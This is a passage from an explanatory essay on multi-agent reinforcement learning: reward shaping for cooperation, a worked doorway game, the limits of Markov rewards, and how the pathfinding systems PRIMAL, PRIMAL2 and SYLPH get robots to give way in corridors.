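The added term describes how a change in agent *i*'s policy alters the effect of its partner's learning on the joint reward. The factor $\Psi_i$ is 1 divided by the expected logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to its action at the final step. The size of the factor is about 1.4 when that probability is 50 percent and about 9.5 when it is 90 percent, so the correction is stronger when the agent's choice is more certain.

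Computing this term requires information about the partner. Since the two agents share the joint reward and have the same best policy, Malenfant and Richards also tried a version called self-correction, in which an agent uses only its own policy:

1. The agent separates its rewards into individual ones (below 1) and joint ones (1 or more).
2. It subtracts the individual rewards from its value estimates, which leaves an estimate for the joint reward alone.
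3. It calculates how to change its policy to make the joint reward more likely.
4. It divides this change by the logarithm of the probability of its final action and adds the result to the ordinary update.

In effect, the agent gives extra attention to whatever preceded the joint reward. It needs no access to the partner's policy, but the designer has to tell it which part of the reward is joint.

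In runs of 26,000 episodes, policy gradient agents with and without the corrections all reached fairly high success rates, about 60 percent judging by the paper's charts. The main benefit of the corrections was stability. The ordinary agents' success rate varied widely, with sharp spikes, while it varied less with the full correction and least with self-correction. Malenfant and Richards suggest that including the partner's policy adds noise. Rewarding agents for staying unpredictable, a standard way to keep policies varied, did little to reduce the swings.

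Self-correction was also compared with LOLA, an earlier method in which an agent anticipates how its partner will learn. LOLA needs the partner's policy but not the division of rewards. Two versions of LOLA reached a typical success rate similar to that of self-correction but were less stable, and over the whole of training they did worse than ordinary policy gradient. When only one of the two agents used self-correction, success was still steadier, though it came later and was lower than when both did.

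The experiments support the correction better than the derivation does. The derivation assumes that the episode succeeds and that the two policies are statistically independent. It also equates the expected log-probability with the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness), although the two have opposite signs. However, when Malenfant and Richards reversed the sign of the term in their program, agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it, so the version they used does push agents towards sharing. They also report a correlation of 0.996 between the size of the self-correction term and joint success, but the term is calculated from the joint reward and would be expected to rise with it.

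### Paying for the drop

The paper's appendix reports the most direct test of rewarding a named act. Malenfant and Richards gave policy gradient agents with action history a reward of 1, once per episode, for dropping the key after opening their own door. Joint success rose faster than without the bonus, but the bonus didn't solve the game. After 10,000 episodes, the agents were still failing in about half or more of all episodes.

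One reason may be that the bonus rewards only one step in the sequence. An agent earns it even if it then blocks the way or picks the key up again, and its partner still has to find the key and reach the other door. Malenfant and Richards tested the bonus only on agents that could already learn to share, so it is unknown whether it would help MAPPO agents learn to do so. Those agents open their doors but keep the key, and they seem to be the ones the bonus could help most.

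Penalising the opposite behaviour backfired. Agents that lost points for every step they held the key after opening their door learned to avoid the key altogether. The paper gives the penalty as both 0.5 and 1 point per step. An agent choosing at random among six actions would hold the key for about five more steps before dropping it, so even at the lower figure it would lose 2.5 points, five times what it earned by opening the door. Never touching the key is safer, at least until the agent has learned to drop it immediately.

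The two rewards already in the game also worked best together. With only the individual reward, agents raced for the key and never shared it. With only the joint reward, they succeeded much less often than with both, presumably because the smaller, individual reward teaches an agent what the key does. Adding small random rewards around the normal ones also severely reduced success.

The successful bonus paid only once, and only if the agent's door was open. Suppose the designer instead paid 0.1 for every drop. If picking up and dropping the key takes two steps, an agent could do it 75 times in an episode and collect 7.5 points before discounting, compared with 1.5 for opening both doors. The agent would also have a reason to keep the key from its partner, because opening the second door ends the episode. The bonus for cooperation would create a selfish motive that the original game didn't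 have. Agents in Cleanup had no such loop to exploit.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that some well-known bugs in reward shaping have a similar cause: the rewards don't have the potential form. A potential-based version would remove the loop. The designer could assign a potential of *b* to states in which the agent's door is open and the key is free, and zero to states in which the agent holds the key. Dropping the key would then earn γ*b*, and picking it up on the next step would give a reward of −*b*, which discounts to −γ*b*, so the two rewards would cancel.

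Such shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, as Devlin and Kudenko also prove in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. This is an advantage in the Manitokan task, where sharing the key is already in each agent's interest and the designer only wants the agents to learn to share it sooner. Malenfant and Richards did not test this kind of shaping, and the partner would still have to find the key and work out what to do with it.

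## Two agents at a doorway: a worked example

Dropping the key helps only once the agent's own door is open, but the designer can specify that condition in advance. Giving way at a doorway has no condition this simple, for reasons that are easiest to see in a game small enough to solve by hand.

### The payoffs

Two agents reach a doorway from opposite sides at the same moment. Only one fits through at a time, and each chooses Go or Wait without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is the row agent's reward and the second is the other agent's:

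| | The other goes | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |
| Wait | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |

If both go, they jam the doorway and get nothing. If both wait, they lose time. They reach the best total, 7, only when one goes and the other waits.

In this game, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. Waiting earns 3 instead of 0 if the other agent goes, and going earns 4 instead of 1 if the other agent waits. This differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the other player does. The game also fails two of the conditions for a sequential social dilemma if "wait" counts as cooperating, because a lone cooperator gets 3 while two cooperators get only 1 each.

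In *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, Merrick and Shafi (2013) call games with this order of payoffs by their usual name, Leader. Their examples are two pedestrians at a turnstile, two drivers at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and two cars merging from separate lanes. Leader has two equilibria in which one agent goes and the other waits, and the agents disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. Merrick and Shafi add that real drivers often avoid the game, for example by flashing their headlights to give up the right of way.

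### A bonus for waiting

Suppose the designer adds an intrinsic reward of *b* for waiting, like the bonus for "cooperate" that removed the dilemma from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against an agent that waits, waiting now earns 1 + *b* and going still earns 4. If *b* is above 3, waiting is better whatever the other agent does. Both agents then always wait, and their total environment reward is 2.

Below 3, the result depends on whether the agents can take different roles. Suppose they are identical: they have the same policy, they see the same thing, and nothing marks one of them as first. All they can do is go with the same probability *p*. In equilibrium, going and waiting must earn the same on average, or each agent would always choose the better one:

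$$4(1-p) = (3+b)\,p + (1+b)(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{3-b}{6}$$

Exactly one agent goes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which earns the pair 7, and both wait with probability (1 − *p*)², which earns them 2. Leaving out the bonus itself, their average total is

$$14p(1-p) + 2(1-p)^2 = 2 + 10p - 12p^2$$

| Bonus | Chance that each agent goes | Both go | Both wait | Exactly one goes | Average total |
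|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 17% | 34% | 49% | 4.08 |
| 1 | 33% | 11% | 44% | 44% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 17% | 3% | 69% | 28% | 3.33 |
| Above 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |

The best bonus is 0.5, which raises the total from 4 to 49/12, or about 4.08. It helps slightly because it replaces some collisions with standoffs, which are less bad. But it can't make the agents choose different moves more often, because two identical agents that choose independently differ at most half the time, and these agents already differ half the time without a bonus.

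### Sharing the reward

An outcome-based reward also gives an average total of 49/12. Suppose each agent receives the sum of both rewards, so that both get 7 if exactly one goes, 2 if both wait and 0 if both go. Their interests are now identical. Going earns 7(1 − *p*) on average and waiting earns 7*p* + 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 5/12, where each comes to 49/12.

The total for two identical agents depends only on *p*, their chance of going, whatever reward led them to choose it. That total is 2 + 10*p* − 12*p*², which is at most 49/12, so no intrinsic reward can raise it above that. Varying the social value orientation also makes little difference. As the angle rises from 0° to 90°, *p* falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the total stays between 4 and 4.08.

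Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) analyse this situation in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. In their example, two identical self-driving taxis share a reward of 2 if one drives a group home and the other drives a group to work, and 1 if both make the same trip. If both taxis must follow the same policy, the best one is for each to choose its trip by tossing its own coin, which earns 1.5 on average. They prove that in any game with a shared reward, the best policy that identical agents can follow is a Nash equilibrium. Here, if only one taxi changes its policy, the average stays at 1.5 because the other still tosses a coin.

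The taxis can do better if both change at once in different ways. At the doorway, if one agent goes with probability 5/12 + ε and the other with probability 5/12 − ε, their total is 49/12 + 12ε². The total rises as the difference between them grows, so agents that learn separate policies can improve in a way that agents with one shared policy can't.

### Conflict of interest and the need to break a tie

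Now give the agents their own rewards back, and let both see the same coin toss. Heads means that the agent on the north side goes, and tails means that the agent on the south side goes. A selfish agent has no reason to disobey. If the other is about to go, waiting earns 3 instead of 0, and if the other is about to wait, going earns 4 instead of 1. The total is 7 every time:

| | No way to break the tie | Shared coin toss |
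|---|---|---|
| Each agent gets its own reward | 4.00 | 7 |
| Both agents get the summed reward | 4.08 | 7 |

The two agents at the doorway have a conflict of interest, since each would rather be the one that goes. They also have to break a tie, and would have to even if their interests were identical. With these payoffs, removing the conflict adds at most 0.08 to the total, while breaking the tie adds about 3.

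Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues (2021), in *Classification by decomposition*, offer a way to measure the conflict. They split every two-player game into a part where both players get the same payoff and a part where one player's gain is the other's loss. The common part is the average of the two payoffs:

| | Common part | Conflict part |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway: both wait | 1 | 0 |
| Doorway: one goes | 3.5 | +0.5 for the one that goes, −0.5 for the other |
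| Doorway: both go | 0 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: one defects | 2.5 | +2.5 for the defector, −2.5 for the other |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both defect | 1 | 0 |

A player who defects against a cooperator lowers the common part by 0.5 but gains 2.5 from the conflict part, so the player benefits from defecting. At the doorway, the conflict part is never large enough to make an agent act against the common interest. An agent that goes while the other waits raises the common part by 2.5 and also gains 0.5 from the conflict part. An agent that waits while the other goes loses 0.5 from the conflict part but raises the common part by 3.5.

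A coin toss would no longer be enough if the waiting agent got −1 instead of 3, perhaps because the first agent locked the door behind it. The payoffs would then be in the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Going would be better whatever the other agent did, so the loser of the toss would have a reason to ignore it.

The conflict also matters more when the same agents meet repeatedly. An agent that always waits gets 3 each time while its partner gets 4. Böörs and colleagues point out that the fair solution in Leader is to alternate, which here gives each agent 3.5 on average. But the agents have to remember who went last, and each would prefer to go first.

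### Ways to break the tie

The simplest way is to let each agent learn its own policy. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove that this can work. They study the XOR game, in which two agents share a reward of 1 if they choose different actions and get nothing otherwise. Agents that share one policy can earn at most 0.5 on average, but agents with separate policies can learn to earn 1 with a policy gradient method, because any small difference between them grows during training.

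Fu and colleagues also prove that value decomposition cannot represent this game's payoffs. Under value decomposition, each agent picks its best action from its own part of the team value, without looking at the other's choice. If "go" and "wait" are equally good for each agent, the method treats all four combinations as equally good. If one action looks better to an agent, the method rules out one of the two correct answers.

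Two agents with separate policies can get through the doorway if one always goes first and the other always waits. This works as long as the same two agents keep meeting, but two copies of the one that goes first will jam the doorway every time they meet.

Agents can also use random numbers. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) builds on Angluin's 1980 proof that identical, anonymous processors cannot break a tie deterministically. In the paper, all agents use the same policy, but each one draws and broadcasts a random number on every step. These numbers temporarily rank the agents. High-ranked agents mostly ignore the others, while low-ranked agents take the high-ranked ones into account. In the XOR game, this method succeeded every time, whereas the deterministic methods succeeded about half the time.

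The numbers help because the agents can compare them. Two agents tossing private coins at the doorway also act randomly, but they still get only 4.08. Agents also have to learn how to use the shared numbers. For example, a policy that Patil and colleagues trained on two agents choosing among three actions did not carry over to three agents.

Agents can also use a difference that already exists in the world. Emmons and colleagues note that agents with the same policy can behave differently because their actions depend on their situation. If agents can see which side of the doorway they are on, their shared policy can include the rule "the agent on the north side goes first". This convention, a shared rule for who gives way, earns the full 7. But an agent that sees only "a doorway ahead and another agent beyond it" can't follow the rule, because the view is the same from both sides.

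Current language models face the same difficulty. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that identical agents acting on a shared observation chose the same target in one test and the same kitchen station in another. Asking each agent to predict the other did not reliably help, because predicting an identical agent's action involves the same uncertainty as choosing one's own. Deriving a division of labour from the scene worked better. For moving robots, *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (2025) attributes deadlocks to symmetries between the agents and trains a planner to choose a joint strategy for passing.

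### When the helpful move depends on the layout

So far, the agents have faced the same doorway each time, but the layout could also vary. The helpful move is to wait if a partner is already coming through, and to hurry through if the agent itself is in the doorway and the partner is waiting. If the two have met in a passage with a bay behind the agent, the helpful move is to back into the bay.

Consider a bonus *b* for waiting when there are only two kinds of layout. In a fraction *f* of them, waiting helps and going obstructs, and in the rest it is the other way round. An agent that makes the helpful move with probability *q* in either kind of layout collects an average bonus of

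$$b\,[\,fq + (1-f)(1-q)\,]$$

When *f* is one half, this equals *b*/2 whatever *q* is. With a bonus of 1, four simple policies would earn:

| Policy | Bonus where waiting helps | Bonus where waiting obstructs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make the helpful move | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always make the obstructive move | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always go | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfectly helpful agent and the perfectly obstructive one earn the same bonus, so the bonus gives an agent no reason to become more helpful. It does give the agent a reason to wait in every layout, but that helps in only half of them, the same share as always going.

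In general, becoming fully helpful instead of fully obstructive changes the average bonus by *b*(2*f* − 1). If waiting helped in 90 percent of layouts (*f* = 0.9), the change would be 0.8*b*, and the bonus would mostly encourage helping. Removing waste from the river in Cleanup is similar, because it nearly always helps. If waiting helped in fewer than half the layouts, the bonus would favour obstruction.

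A better act-based reward would pay for waiting only when waiting helps. To see what the program that pays it has to know, imagine a one-lane corridor of seven squares running from west to east, with an open room at each end and a bay beside square 2. Agent A is on square 3 and wants to reach the east room. Agent B is on square 5 and wants to reach the west room. B can't get to the bay without passing A, so A should back into it. Changing any one fact changes the answer:

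| What changes | Helpful move for A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Back into the bay |
| A's position: A is already in the bay | Wait |
| B's position: B is still in the east room | Hurry through |
| A's goal: A also wants the west room | Go west without stopping in the bay |
| B's goal: B also wants the east room | Follow B east |
| The map: the bay is beside square 6 | Stay clear while B backs up, then go east |

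A program that ignored one of these facts would treat the first row and the row where that fact changes as the same situation, so it would reward the wrong move in at least one of them. It therefore needs both positions, both goals and the map. If there is a bay beside square 2 and another beside square 6, the situation is symmetric and either agent could equally well back up, so the program also has to break the tie.

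An outcome-based reward avoids this calculation because A receives it when B makes progress, however A brought that about. But A's policy still needs the same information to choose the right move.

### What harmless shaping can change

A bonus that depends on the layout could still reward an agent for repeating the act, as with dropping the key. Potential-based shaping would prevent that. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, it is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to leave a single agent's optimal policies unchanged. With several agents, it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged.

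The one-step doorway game shows why. If the starting position has a potential of 2 and the potential is zero when the game ends, every outcome loses 2 points. The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 become 2, 1, −1 and −2. The differences between them stay the same, so identical agents still go half the time.

Such shaping can help at the doorway, where the good outcomes are already equilibria and the agents only have to find one. It changes what the agents try while they are learning, but it cannot remove the Prisoner's Dilemma.

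Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a game where one agent first chooses between a safe outcome worth 9 and a risky state. In the risky state, the two agents gain 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, they learned to match 72 percent of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100 percent, and one that favoured mismatching lowered it to zero. In the last case, the agents settled for the safe outcome, which is also an equilibrium, instead of learning to mismatch. They learned to mismatch consistently only when Devlin and Kudenko rewarded it with a bonus that was not based on a potential.

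A designer can therefore use a potential to steer separate learners towards a convention for giving way, such as letting the agent on the north side through first. A potential that treats both agents alike can't determine which of two identical agents should go first. In the corridor, the potential could be minus the number of steps the pair would still need under the best joint plan. Backing into a bay would then no longer count as lost progress. But to compute this potential, the designer would need a planner that can already work out which agent should back up.

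*The Sidewalk Problem*, by Isele and Fujimura, shows how shaping can accidentally decide who gives way. In one experiment, two agents controlled by a single learning algorithm approached each other head-on. Isele and Fujimura penalised only one of them for being far from its goal. That agent learned to head straight for its goal, while the other learned to move out of the way and never reached its own, even though the algorithm earned a reward for each agent that arrived. They call the penalty potential-based, but they applied it to the distance at every step, not to the change in distance, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover it. They also propose a narrow doorway as a future test, because agents there have to learn when to wait and when not to.

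### Behaviour that no reward can express

Even a designer who is free to change the equilibria may not be able to write a reward that produces the behavior they want. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start from a set of acceptable policies and look for a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse. The reward may depend on the current state and action, but not on what happened earlier. They prove that no such reward exists for some sets of policies.

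One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. In a doorway version, an agent passes through an east door and a west door, and the designer wants it to wait at exactly one of them, no matter which. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then waiting is optimal at each door, so a policy that waits at both is also optimal, although the designer wanted to exclude it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general rule that a reward determines which actions are optimal in each state, and that every combination of those actions is an optimal policy.

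Suppose two agents meet at a doorway, and each agent's reward depends only on its own move. The designer wants "A goes, B waits" and "A waits, B goes" to tie for the highest total reward. Together, these two outcomes contain the same four individual rewards as "both go" and "both wait", so the two pairs have the same sum. Since neither "both go" nor "both wait" may exceed the highest total, both must equal it. Rewarding individual moves therefore cannot give the outcomes in which the agents differ a higher total than the outcomes in which they make the same move.

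A reward that depends on both agents' moves can still express giving way. The summed reward of 7, 2 or 0 is such a reward, and it is highest for exactly the two good outcomes. But it doesn't determine which of the two the agents will choose, and that was already the main problem for identical agents.

Conventions come closer to the kind of task that Abel and colleagues have in mind. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction is acceptable as long as the agent sticks to it. A designer who wants walkers to keep left everywhere or keep right everywhere, without caring which, is asking for something similar. There are several ways around the limit:

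- The designer can choose a side, since a reward for keeping right is easy to write.
- The state can include some memory, such as the side the agent used last time or who went first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple procedure for constructing such states resolves one of the counterexamples.
- The reward can consist of several numbers instead of one. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that this is enough for every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

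Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. This matters for conventions because two equally good ones can require opposite moves almost everywhere.

Their results are about a single agent and don't cover how it learns, so they don't show whether two agents could learn to give way when a suitable reward exists. But one of their theorems is relevant to changing layouts. It shows that a set of acceptable policies may have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. Doorways pose a more basic problem, because the acceptable policy also changes with the layout. If the state records only the two agents' positions,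 a single reward would have to favour waiting in one building and going in another from the same state. Adding the map and both agents' goals to the state removes the contradiction, but the designer then has to get the reward right for every layout the agents might meet.

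## Robots in narrow corridors: blocking penalties, taught conventions and a partner's reward

A program that rewards the helpful move in a corridor needs both agents' positions, both goals and the map. In a simulated warehouse it has all of these, and it can also run a planner to work out which agent is blocking the other. Simulated warehouse robots therefore show how well a reward for giving way can work when the program has the information it needs.

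Researchers call the task multi-agent pathfinding. Each agent has a start and a goal on a map, usually a grid. On every step, each agent moves to a neighbouring square or waits. Two agents may not occupy the same square or swap squares. The aim is to get all the agents to their goals quickly. In the lifelong version, an agent gets a new goal as soon as it reaches the old one. Researchers then measure throughput, the average number of goals reached per step.

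A central planner can compute all the paths together, but finding the best solution is NP-hard even on sparse grids (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2026, *Pairwise is Not Enough*), so optimal planners slow down badly as teams grow. The alternative is to give every robot a copy of one learned policy that bases its actions mainly on the robot's surroundings. Such a policy can run on any number of robots, but the robots then have to decide among themselves who gives way.

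### Parking on the goal

Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues (2018), in *PRIMAL*, trained teams of eight agents in this way. Each agent sees a window of 10 by 10 squares and knows the direction and distance to its goal. The environment reward is:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving | −0.3 |
| Waiting away from the goal | −0.5 |
| Resting on the goal | 0 |
| Colliding | −2 |
| All agents on their goals at once | +20 |

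Agents that learned only from their own rewards went to their goals as fast as possible and then stayed there, even if they blocked another agent's only route. This is self-defeating because no agent gets the 20 points until the blocked agent arrives.

Discounting probably explains part of it. A reward loses 5 percent of its value per step of delay. To let another agent through, a parked agent has to step off its goal, wait at least one step and step back, because the training rules forbid returning immediately to the square it just left. It loses about 1.05 points by doing this, after discounting. The 20 points are worth 1.5 if the team finishes after 50 steps and only 0.12 after 100. Stepping aside therefore increases the agent's discounted return only if the whole team finishes within about 57 steps, and an episode can last 256.

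Sartoretti and colleagues briefly tried giving joint rewards to agents within sight of each other. They saw no difference in behaviour and dropped the idea. They also decided against a critic shared by all agents, because an agent may not be able to see what lowered the critic's estimate. For example, the critic's estimate may reflect that a long hallway is a dead end when the agent has seen only its entrance.

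### A penalty for being in the way

Instead, they took 2 points from any agent that stayed on its goal while blocking another. To detect blocking, the program uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path:

1. It computes the length of an agent's path from its current position to its goal.
2. It removes one of the other agents from the map and computes the path again.
3. If the new path is more than 10 steps shorter, the removed agent was blocking.
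4. It repeats this for every pair of agents.

Suppose agent A has parked in a passage that agent B wants to use. A receives a penalty if the detour adds 14 steps to B's path, but not if it adds 6. Sartoretti and colleagues set the threshold at 10 steps to match the width of an agent's view, since a longer detour may lead through squares that B can't see.

The penalty makes leaving worthwhile immediately, no matter how far away the end of the episode is. A parked agent loses 2 points per step if it blocks someone, compared with 0.5 if it waits somewhere else.

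This is an act-based reward, but the act has a condition that only a planner can check. An agent that stands still on a square is nearly always obstructing another agent if its absence would save that agent more than 10 steps, whatever the layout. The planner checks this in each layout, so the designer doesn't have to list the cases.

With eight agents, testing every pair takes up to 64 path searches per step, and the number grows with the square of the team size. But the program needs the test only during training. Afterwards, the agents have to recognise blocking from their own limited view. To help them learn this, the network has an extra output that predicts whether the agent is blocking anyone.

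The test has two gaps. It covers only agents resting on their goals, so two agents that meet halfway along a corridor receive no penalty for refusing to back up. It can also miss obstruction that two agents cause together. If both have parked in the same one-lane passage, removing either one leaves the other in the way. The path gets no shorter, so neither agent is penalized.

The blocking penalty was only one of three training aids. In half of the training episodes, a central planner called ODrM* controlled the agents, and the network learned to copy its moves. Sartoretti and colleagues also trained more often on small maps with many obstacles, because agents rarely met on large, open ones. Removing any one of the three aids led to a worse policy. So the penalty helped, but there is no evidence that it would have been enough without the planner's demonstrations.

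In an empty world of 160 by 160 squares, PRIMAL got as many as 1,024 agents to their goals with near-perfect success. In a small world full of obstacles, it began to have trouble with more than 8 agents, while ODrM* could handle 64. Even when PRIMAL failed, it usually got all but a few agents to their goals. Its results were worst on the maps where agents most needed to give way.

### Two rules for corridors

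*PRIMAL2* (Damani, Luo and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on such maps, with long corridors only one agent wide. Guillaume Sartoretti worked on both systems, but PRIMAL2 has no blocking penalty. Its agents lose 0.3 points per step away from the goal, gain 5 for reaching it and lose 2 for a collision. The penalty was no longer necessary because, in the new task, agents do not stay at their goals. An agent that reaches its goal immediately gets a new one in the lifelong version and disappears from the map in the one-shot version.

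What remained was the problem of two agents meeting in a corridor. Agents without any training in coordination took their own shortest paths and ignored everyone else. Damani and colleagues therefore wrote two conventions:

- An agent does not enter a corridor while another agent is moving through it in the opposite direction.
- An agent inside a corridor does not turn back unless there is a deadlock.

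The second rule makes the first easier to follow. If nobody turns back, an agent's direction of travel shows which end of the corridor it will leave by. The program therefore marks a corridor's entrance in an agent's observation whenever somebody inside is heading towards that entrance. The agent can then follow the first rule without knowing the other agent's goal or seeing the whole corridor.

Damani and colleagues did not try to teach the conventions through rewards. They argue that agents learn selfish policies and that "rewards cannot effectively capture and reinforce such conventions". Instead, the program labels each of the agent's five possible moves as valid or invalid. Moves into walls or other agents are invalid, and so are moves that break a convention. The network learns from these labels through a supervised loss, a measure of error that training reduces directly. In its usual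 form, the loss for one step is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left[v_i \log p_i + (1-v_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if move *i* is valid and 0 if it isn't, and $p_i$ is the network's score for that move, between 0 and 1. The loss is small when valid moves have high scores and invalid ones have low scores. During training, the program also lets agents choose only from the valid moves. As in PRIMAL, about half of the episodes consist of copying ODrM*.

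By the end of training, more than 99.5 percent of the moves the agents chose were valid. In a team of 1,000 agents, though, a 0.5 percent error rate would still mean five invalid moves per step. The figure also counts avoiding walls, which is easy to learn, so it doesn't show how well the agents follow the two conventions.

To measure the benefit, Damani and colleagues trained a version without the conventions and another that also lacked the corridor information. Both performed almost the same as the full version with up to 64 agents. With 128 or more, the full version had about 10 percent higher throughput. They suggest that in small teams, the loss of freedom cancels out the gains from order. An agent that waits outside an occupied corridor loses time, and waiting helps only if there is enough traffic to cause a jam.

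The conventions probably account for only a small part of the improvement over PRIMAL. On standard test maps with 128 to 512 agents, throughput rose from 0.31 to 0.55 in mazes and from 0.74 to 1.49 in warehouses, gains of roughly 80 and 100 percent. PRIMAL2's agents also had a map of distances to their goals and a forecast of their neighbours' positions over the next three steps, and they trained on maps with corridors.

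Some agents still got stuck repeating the same movements. In the one-shot tests, the share of episodes in which every agent arrived fell as teams grew, but the share in which at least 95 percent of agents arrived stayed almost constant. A few looping agents therefore caused many of the failures. A rule about entering corridors doesn't help an agent that is stuck in a loop outside one.

### Could a penalty have taught the same rules?

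The claim by Damani and colleagues is too strong as a statement about what rewards can express. Whether an agent is entering a corridor against oncoming traffic can be determined from the current situation and the agent's move, as long as the situation includes which way the others are heading. The program already checks this to produce its labels, and it could just as well subtract 2 points for each violation. In the example of waiting at exactly one of two doors, however, no reward based only on the current situation and the agent's move can pick out the acceptable policies.

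The better argument for labels is that agents learn from them faster. A label gives information about all five moves, including those the agent did not try, whereas a penalty gives information only about the move the agent made, and only after it has broken the rule. The learning algorithm must then still solve the credit assignment problem. Damani and colleagues say that labels worked better than rewards in practice for moves whose validity doesn't depend on earlier events, but they give no figures for a version with penalties.

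PRIMAL's penalty for parking is evidence that a reward can discourage obstruction when a program can detect it. In both systems, detecting obstruction is the hard part, and it requires either a planner or a rule about corridors. Once the designer has such a rule, a reward is only one way to use it, and perhaps not the most efficient.

### Choosing a partner

In *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas*, He, Duhan and colleagues (2024) returned to rewards, this time based on another agent's outcomes. All agents in their system, SYLPH, share one network, which He and colleagues argue makes the agents behave alike and get stuck at symmetric bottlenecks. SYLPH uses social value orientation to make them behave differently.

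Earlier systems usually gave each agent a fixed angle. He and colleagues find this reasonable in Cleanup and Harvest, which they describe as tasks with a clear division of labour. In pathfinding, the same robot may have to insist on going first at one junction and yield at the next. This contrast with pathfinding holds for Cleanup, where a group can do well if the same two agents always clean, but it holds less well for Harvest, where no agent has a special job and all need to show restraint.

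An agent in SYLPH shares in the reward of one partner at a time. He and colleagues rejected the average reward of everyone nearby because it would include agents that have nothing to do with the current conflict. This may also be why joint rewards made no difference in PRIMAL. The program chooses partners as follows:

1. It uses A* to find every agent's shortest path, ignoring the other agents.
2. It looks for squares that two agents' paths share. If both would leave the square in the same direction, there is no conflict.
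3. If the directions differ, it adds a score for that square, which is higher the sooner the agents would get there.
4. Each agent's partner is the agent with which it has the highest total score. If it has no conflicts, it becomes its own partner.
5. The agent keeps its partner until the conflict between their paths has gone.

The total score for agents *i* and *j* is

$$O_{ij} = \sum_{v}\left(\gamma^{t_i(v)} + \gamma^{t_j(v)}\right)$$

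where the sum covers the squares *v* on which their directions differ, $t_i(v)$ is the number of steps agent *i* needs to get there, and γ is 0.95.

In the seven-square corridor from the doorway example, agent A stands on square 3 and heads east, while B stands on square 5 and heads west. Their paths conflict on squares 3, 4 and 5, which gives a score of about 5.7. Suppose the path of a third agent, C, crosses A's at one square, 10 steps from A and 6 from C. The score for A and C is only 1.3, so A chooses B. If B were also heading east, the score for A and B would be zero.

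The choice need not be mutual, since B may have a bigger conflict with somebody else. Making the choice also requires everyone's position and goal and the whole map, the same information a program would need to reward the right move directly. But the planner only has to decide who is likely to conflict with whom, not which move is right.

### Two rewards and five angles

Each agent has two policies. One chooses an angle *Z* from five values between 0° and 45°. The other chooses a move, given that angle. The corresponding rewards are

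$$R^{\text{angle}} = \frac{R_i + R_p}{\rho}, \qquad R^{\text{move}} = R_i\cos Z + R_p\sin Z$$

where $R_i$ is the agent's own reward, $R_p$ is its partner's, and ρ is a scaling constant. The reward for the angle is the pair's total, so the agent should choose whatever angle leads to the best result for both. The reward for the move is the familiar formula for social value orientation, with a single partner in place of the group.

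Suppose an agent can back into a bay, which takes it 4 extra steps but saves its partner 10. At 0.3 points per step, the agent loses 1.2 points and its partner gains 3. Backing up is worthwhile if 3 sin *Z* is greater than 1.2 cos *Z*, which means *Z* must be above about 22°. If hurrying through would save the pair more time, hurrying earns more under the same reward, so the designer doesn't have to specify either move.

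At 45°, an agent yields whenever its partner gains more than the agent loses. This is a sensible upper limit, because beyond 45° the agent would also yield when the pair as a whole was worse off, and it would give less weight to reaching its own goal.

The training is more complicated than the two formulas suggest because He and colleagues deliberately swap the learning signals. They adjust the policy for moves using an estimate of how good the agent's angle was, and the policy for angles using an estimate of how good its move was. If the first estimate comes from the pair's total, as the formulas imply, the agent learns its moves partly from a plain reward shared by two agents. The angle may matter less as a weight than as a signal that leads agents with the same network to act differently.

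He and colleagues also claim to prove that the reward for the move can never rise as the angle increases, since every reward in their system is zero or negative. They conclude that an agent without a conflict will tend to choose a selfish angle. The claim holds when both agents are on their way to their goals, but not in general:

| Agent's own reward | Partner's reward | Weighted reward at 0° | At 45° |
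|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (moving) | −0.3 (moving) | −0.30 | −0.42 |
| −0.3 (moving) | 0 (on its goal) | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| −2 (collision) | 0 (on its goal) | −2.00 | −1.41 |

In the second and third rows, the agent gets a better score by choosing 45° without helping anyone. Rewards for cooperation are supposed to avoid this kind of loophole. The experiments don't show whether agents exploited it.

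### Who pays for a collision

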